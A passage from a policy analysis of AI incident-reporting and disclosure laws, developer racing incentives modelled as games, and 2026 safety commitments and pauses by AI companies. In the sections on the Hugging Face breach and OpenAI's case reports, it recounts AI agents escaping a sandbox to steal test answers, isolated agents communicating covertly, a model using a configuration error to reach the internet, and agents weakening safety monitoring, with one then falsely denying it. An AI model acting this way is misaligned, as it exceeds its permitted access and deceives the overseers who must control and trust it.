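| **Whistleblowers** | Protects employees who report catastrophic dangers | General state employment law | Protection and confidential channels | EU whistleblower law |

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* emphasises New York's shorter deadline. Illinois has the same deadline, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, a first according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

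The American penalties are small relative to developers' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with annual sales of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU could fine a company with €50 billion in turnover up to €1.5 billion.

### Capabilities and incidents

The deadlines in the table apply only to incidents. California also imposes two duties on developers that can reveal a dangerous capability, but both have gaps.

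When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months.

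Suppose a large developer finds that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. The quarterly summary covers risks from the company's own use of the model, but the danger here is misuse by outsiders, so the company could argue that it doesn't have to tell the state anything yet.

If the company releases the model in June, it must publish a summary of its assessment. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, which is sensible because the public should not get instructions for making nerve agents. But while the law requires the company to keep the full version for five years, it does not require the company to send the government a copy. Officials who could prepare for the danger may therefore see only the same redacted summary as everyone else.

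The European code comes closer to a duty to report capabilities. Companies that sign it promise to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, generally by the time the model goes on sale. This lets the office see information that would be unsafe to publish, but it might not learn of a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

Illinois's audits could also help, because an outsider will examine what a company has done. But Latham & Watkins describes them as compliance audits. Like the certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without discovering what its model can do.

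### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that the rules on incidents are also narrow. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in a closed environment without internet access (a sandbox). The agents used an unknown flaw to escape, then attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

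Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report this. All three use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, a death or more than $1 billion in damage, and the breach caused nothing of the kind. The fourth category has three conditions, and an incident must meet them all:

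| Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly. The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but it was not clear whether they had tried to hide this |
| It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour | Probably. OpenAI was testing hacking skills but did not intend an attack on a real company |
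| The incident showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Doubtful. The damage was limited and a long way from mass injury |

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the laws arguably did not apply, but later findings make the first condition easier to meet. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. It remains doubtful that the third condition was met. That condition is also an odd test for whether a company must file a report, because officials may need the report to judge the risk.

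Even if California's law did apply, the required report would have revealed little. It needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI could have met these requirements without explaining how secure the sandbox was, how it had instructed the agents, or how long it took to notice the escape. Its voluntary announcement contained about as much as the law would have required.

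The European code may fit this kind of event better, since it calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the EU's rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI had released only one of the two models.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose a security failure. Companies would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. In an emergency, they could send a brief notice first and a full account later. These rules would have covered the breach. They would also bring incident reporting closer to capability disclosure, because people often learn what a model can do from an unexpected escape.

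### Would the laws have required this year's warnings?

California's law, SB 53, was already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. It treats a model as deployed once its developer lets another organisation use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, so the law probably required Anthropic to publish a summary of the model's catastrophic risks. The system card would have met that requirement.

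But most of what made the announcement useful was voluntary. The law did not require Anthropic to compare the model with earlier ones, report flaws to software makers or give defenders access. It may also have required little disclosure about hacking, because a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight" or escapes the control of its developer or user. A model that made a human hacker far more effective could fall outside the definition, although helping hackers is one of the main dangers of a model like Mythos Preview.

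The cryptographic weaknesses are a clearer case, in which the state laws would probably have let Anthropic and OpenAI stay silent. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so California did not require a public report on those models. No incident had occurred either, and a mathematical discovery is hard to describe as a risk from internal use.

Biden's order might have done better, because it required companies to report tests of a model's ability to find software flaws, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule would have let the department ask about anything that raised national security concerns. But the department would have asked its questions only after a quarterly notice, so it might still have waited months for answers.

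Kolt and colleagues' scheme would have covered the discovery, since their examples include evidence that a model can compromise "cryptographic systems or protocols". But they would send such evidence to competing developers and independent experts as well as to government. That would be too many people for a weakness that could take years to fix, unless the reports left out the method. The clearinghouse would suit this case better because its coordinator could choose the recipients.

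### The case for and against compulsory reporting

Vague requirements are a more serious problem with compulsory reporting than cost, which is the most common objection but probably the weakest for companies of this size. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had the legislature amend it.

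Experts interviewed for the clearinghouse proposal had similar complaints. If the law does not make clear which capabilities count, a cautious company may report everything, and officials could miss an important report. In 2026, PHP's security team had the same problem with reports of software flaws. A company might also report too little if it fears that a finding falls outside the law's protections.

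Leaks are harder to guard against. SB 53 limits access to reports about internal use to officials who need to see them, and exempts the reports from public-records law. These rules keep journalists and competitors from getting the reports through records requests, but they don't stop a foreign spy from stealing them. The best protection is probably to collect less information, as the clearinghouse would do by leaving out training methods.

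Secrecy can also keep reports from people who could act on them. California may share incident reports with its governor, its legislature and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Arnold and Llerena object that some states restrict the sharing of reports on internal use, which are among the most likely to matter for national security. An Illinois emergency agency that responds well to floods may not know what to do with a report about an AI-designed virus.

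Weak expertise is a reason to improve the agencies, but critics can fairly ask why companies should hand over secrets before the agencies improve. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. They accept that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

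A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage testing. SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal risks, so a company can report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for assessments and let companies combine reports or remove names, so that a company that tests thoroughly does not appear more dangerous than one that barely tests. Regular reports would also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

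The alternative is to make voluntary reporting more reliable. The researchers who proposed the clearinghouse suggest contracts in which a company promises complete information and the government promises to protect it, use it only for agreed purposes and follow set procedures if someone requests it under public-records law. A company that distrusts a general promise of confidentiality might accept a contract. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company has less reason to sign the more it has to hide.

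### Voluntary testing and pending federal bills

The federal government has mostly chosen the voluntary approach. In spring 2026, after Mythos Preview appeared, the White House drafted an order for national security reviews of new models. CPO Magazine reports that the draft had more compulsory elements and allowed up to 90 days for each review, and that it collapsed in mid-May after technology executives lobbied against it.

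In his 2 June order, President Trump asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order places no formal obligations on developers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) think the arrangement could still become a basis for stronger federal oversight.

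The order also calls for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury, that is much narrower than the clearinghouse researchers proposed in 2024. It would collect information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, so a developer that found a biological capability would still need somewhere else to report it. Brianna Rosen, a research director at the think tank IAPS, argued in its published response that decisions about which models to review should also consider other dangerous capabilities.

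The Congressional Research Service found in July that the order did not define the models it covered, that major developers could decline to take part, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse. The government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every leading developer or require the results to be made public.

States have continued to pass AI laws despite opposition from the White House. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump issued an order against state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review. His June 2026 order did not address whether federal rules should override state ones, so developers could not assume that the federal government would remove their new duties.

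Two proposals in Congress would go further than the June order. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. Biden's order and California's law both lack a duty to test.

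## Whether AI developers put safety first

State laws now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies still mostly choose what to promise in them. Some people think developers that promise more and keep their promises will gain a competitive advantage. Others think competition will lead developers to gradually weaken their promises.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can improve a whole industry by example, a theory he calls a "race to the top". His reasoning is that competitors can copy the safety methods the company publishes, and that they have to match its practices or lose talented staff to it. When recruits tell Amodei that a responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies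 soon become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check this. Safety frameworks are a better-documented example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that such frameworks later became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

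Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" instead. Responsible Care showed how this can happen, because chemical companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

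### A game between two developers

A simple game shows when each theory is right. Suppose developers A and B each choose either to be careful, which takes time, or to race. The points below stand for everything they value, including profit, reputation and avoiding a disaster.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

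A and B both do best if both are careful, but each does worst if it alone is careful. A's choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that B will be careful. Being careful gives A an average of 4*p* points, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is better only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above 2/3.

Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B will be careful. A expects 2 points from being careful and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Now suppose B publishes its safety tests and lets an outsider check them. If 80 per cent of careful developers would do this but only 20 per cent of racing ones, A should raise its estimate to 80 per cent. Being careful is now worth 3.2 points to A and racing 2.8, so A chooses to be careful. B needs to trust A as well, so both need to disclose.

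A press release about B's commitment to safety would not have persuaded A, because a racing developer would be just as willing to issue one. If A initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is careful, a disclosure can change A's decision only if a careful developer is more than twice as likely as a racing one to make it. Acts that require a sacrifice are more convincing because a developer that plans to race has less reason to make that sacrifice.

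All this depends on the reward for racing against a careful rival. If it rises from 3 points to 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate a huge market, A does better by racing whatever B does, even if A is certain that B will be careful. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 4 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Disclosure cannot solve it, because even if B proves that it is careful, A still gets more by racing.

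A penalty for racing could solve this problem. If fines, lost customers or departing staff reduced a developer's payoff from racing by 1.5 points, A would get 3.5 points for racing against a careful rival and 0.5 for racing against another racer. A would then be careful whenever it thought B was more likely than not to be careful. If the prize is large, a safety-first norm has to impose a penalty of this kind.

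Nobody can measure which version of the game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of people who want to race to artificial general intelligence, and disputes that assumption. The paper argues that these people may overestimate the prize, that haste increases the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, the reward is closer to 3 than to 5, and credible disclosure could do a lot of good.

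### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Disclosure can also backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

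A team gets 1 point if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such bitter rivals know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so its expected gain is ε*s*/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the risk of disaster by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/2. If μ is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

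If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because with any more a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. Averaged over all possible leads, the model gives these results for two teams:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
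|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (*e* = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Bitter rivals (*e* = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest, but AI companies test their own models, so only the last two columns are realistic. When μ is 2, bitter rivals are safer if they keep their capabilities secret. The milder rivals in the last row are safer if they share them. Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build trust.

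The model deals with a rival's capability, and the two-developer game with how careful the rival is. Ideally, a developer would reveal its safeguards to rivals but not its lead. In practice, an announcement like the one about Claude Mythos Preview reveals both.

Each team in the model also chooses only once, while real companies can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to pace themselves, and assumes that they learn about rivals' internal AI models only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, which makes breaking it more attractive.

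The prisoner's dilemma above can illustrate this if the companies play it every month for two years. A company that keeps the agreement gets 4 points a month, or 96 in all. One that secretly races gets 5 a month until its rival notices, then 2 a month once both are racing. If the rival notices after 3 months, the cheat gets 57 points in all. If the rival takes 18 months to notice, the cheat gets 102.

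Secrecy can make a single short race safer but a long one more dangerous. AI development looks more like a long race, which favours openness about internal models. This argument is weaker if companies think the race is nearly over. Even with a delay of three months, companies gain by cheating once fewer than four and a half months remain.

Two other studies suggest what pushes developers to cut corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a model in which a disaster hurts mainly the developer that caused it. This gives developers a reason to be careful that they would lack if the victims were strangers, as most victims of a weapon would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked people to choose between safe and unsafe development, and varied how much risk they ran. As its title indicates, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development.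 The greatest danger of an impressive announcement could therefore be that it shows other companies they are losing.

### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised to test models for biological and cyber risks before release, share information about dangers, protect their models from theft, and report publicly on what the models could do.

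At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 setting out which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits, regardless of what rivals did.

Four of the White House companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its information-sharing agreement suits the two-developer game because rivals can share evidence of their precautions without making it public. But Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot are not members.

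### How well they kept their promises

Several groups have tried to score the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the frameworks companies published after the Seoul summit. A Stanford-led team produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, publishes the AI Safety Index.

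| Assessment | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments | Average just over 50%; OpenAI highest, at 83% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria | From 8% to 35% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build models and how people use them | Average 40, down from 58 in 2024; IBM highest, at 95 |
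| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Experts graded eight companies | Anthropic and OpenAI highest, at C+ |

These scores mostly measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Eleven of the 16 companies in Wang's study scored zero for protecting their models from theft, but a company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details secret. The transparency index fell partly because its questions got tougher and it covered a different group of companies. All four assessments predate the events of 2026.

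One result from the study of safety frameworks counts against the race to the top. The best company scored 35 per cent, but a company could score 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices its competitors had already published. If good examples influenced rivals as strongly as Amodei believes, that gap should be smaller.

Companies have also published system cards late or not at all. In 2025, Google was slow to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card the following month. Critics complained each time, but there is little sign that any of the companies lost customers.

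Published danger thresholds have worked better. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company waited for proof that its model was dangerous, though both could have. Their safeguards also block some legitimate scientists, so the companies lose business.

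### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It replaced that promise with a more flexible policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main argument for narrowing its safety pledge was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the company as saying that if others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of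 effective regulation.

In terms of the two-developer game, Anthropic was saying that it expected to be the only careful developer and to end up with nothing. That fear was reasonable, but the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did, and so gave them a reason to expect restraint from Anthropic. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz relays the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

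Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old policy, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to pause. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), emphasizes disclosure more, with sections on risk reports and outside review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, which shows that a company can easily change its own rules.

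Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale less than two months after dropping the promise. This shows that a company can exercise restraint without having promised it, but its rivals cannot base their plans on that restraint if they have no reason to expect it.

### OpenAI's pauses and case reports

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and slowed work on it. On 18 August it began a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These steps were roughly what Anthropic had said one company should not commit to taking. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's view that the whole field would need shared standards but that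 OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then paused work a second time, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause covered more of its work than the one in August, though it lasted only 11 days. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

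These acts are weaker evidence that a norm binds OpenAI if a company that cared only about winning would have done the same. The pauses may be such a case. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives that incident as one of its reasons for slowing down. Even a reckless company might pause to fix its security after a public incident, since another one could bring more lawsuits.

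The warning about Astra is stronger evidence. Outsiders did not know what the model could do, and OpenAI's report that it might have reached the critical level invited scrutiny from regulators and committed the company to more safeguards. The warning also benefited OpenAI by advertising a powerful product.

OpenAI has also been unusually open about its agents' misbehaviour. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two newer cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

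These incident reports also show other developers what such agents can do. A company gains little from admitting that it doesn't understand its own product, so this disclosure is hard to dismiss as advertising. Most of the reports came out months after the events, which made them less useful to other developers. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how typical they are.

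### Moonshot weakens its own model

In a more surprising example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October. The change reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

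The new model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement and was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot's change gives only modest protection. Users can also train an open-weight model further, which might restore some of the capability Moonshot removed.

Moonshot described how it measured and reduced its model's ability to write attacks, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusual for a product launch. The disclosure matters more than the reduction. By publishing the before and after scores, the company revealed that it was selling a weaker product than it could have made, and customers who test their own security might have preferred the stronger one. It also showed critics how much hacking ability was left.

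Moonshot may have had other motives. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the announcement amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and foreign customers might avoid a Chinese model they saw as a weapon. Still, the company does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its decision is some evidence that careful practices can spread beyond the companies that promised to follow them, as one would expect from a race to the top.

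### The statement against Anthropic

A "safety first" norm depends on people objecting when a developer breaks it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety and others released a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause.

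*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nobel and Turing prizewinners, as well as Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Signatories who want AI to slow down probably had different complaints from those who want it to speed up. Some may have objected more to Anthropic's habit of calling itself safe than to its risks.

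Investors did not seem to mind, and the share sale raised a record $81 billion. Staff may be a more serious problem, since the company depends on its reputation to recruit them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

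The argument about what Anthropic has sacrificed began before the statement. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt the company, and Amodei answered with a list of decisions that he said had been expensive. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*:

- Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker safety policy, and a draft bill that would override parts of state AI laws.
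- Amodei's included support for California's AI law, strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and some other matters better, but called the computing deals ordinary business. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list hurt the company a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced the company's decisions in several cases.

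The biological filters are probably the best evidence on Amodei's list. They refuse some legitimate biologists, so Anthropic loses customers for as long as they run, and they don't bring the publicity and close ties with large companies that it gained by holding back Mythos.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. It is a better test than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic had no public break-in to recover from. However, the announcement came 12 days after the critical statement, when Anthropic had good reason to want better publicity.

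*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months in 2025.

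Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, so investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company. But Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which could also have moved the shares, so the rise is a poor measure of what the delay cost. The company is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, which is harder to dismiss as symbolic.

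Amodei's proposals for other companies are stricter than what Anthropic will do alone. He wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build its successor, but Anthropic will try only 14 days for now. A company would behave this way if it were willing to be careful but doubted that its rivals would be.

Some critics think even the stricter version is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he believes making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. If he is right, a company could make a real sacrifice without removing most of the danger.

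Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Waiting longer while competitors released better models would hurt the company much more than the first six weeks did.
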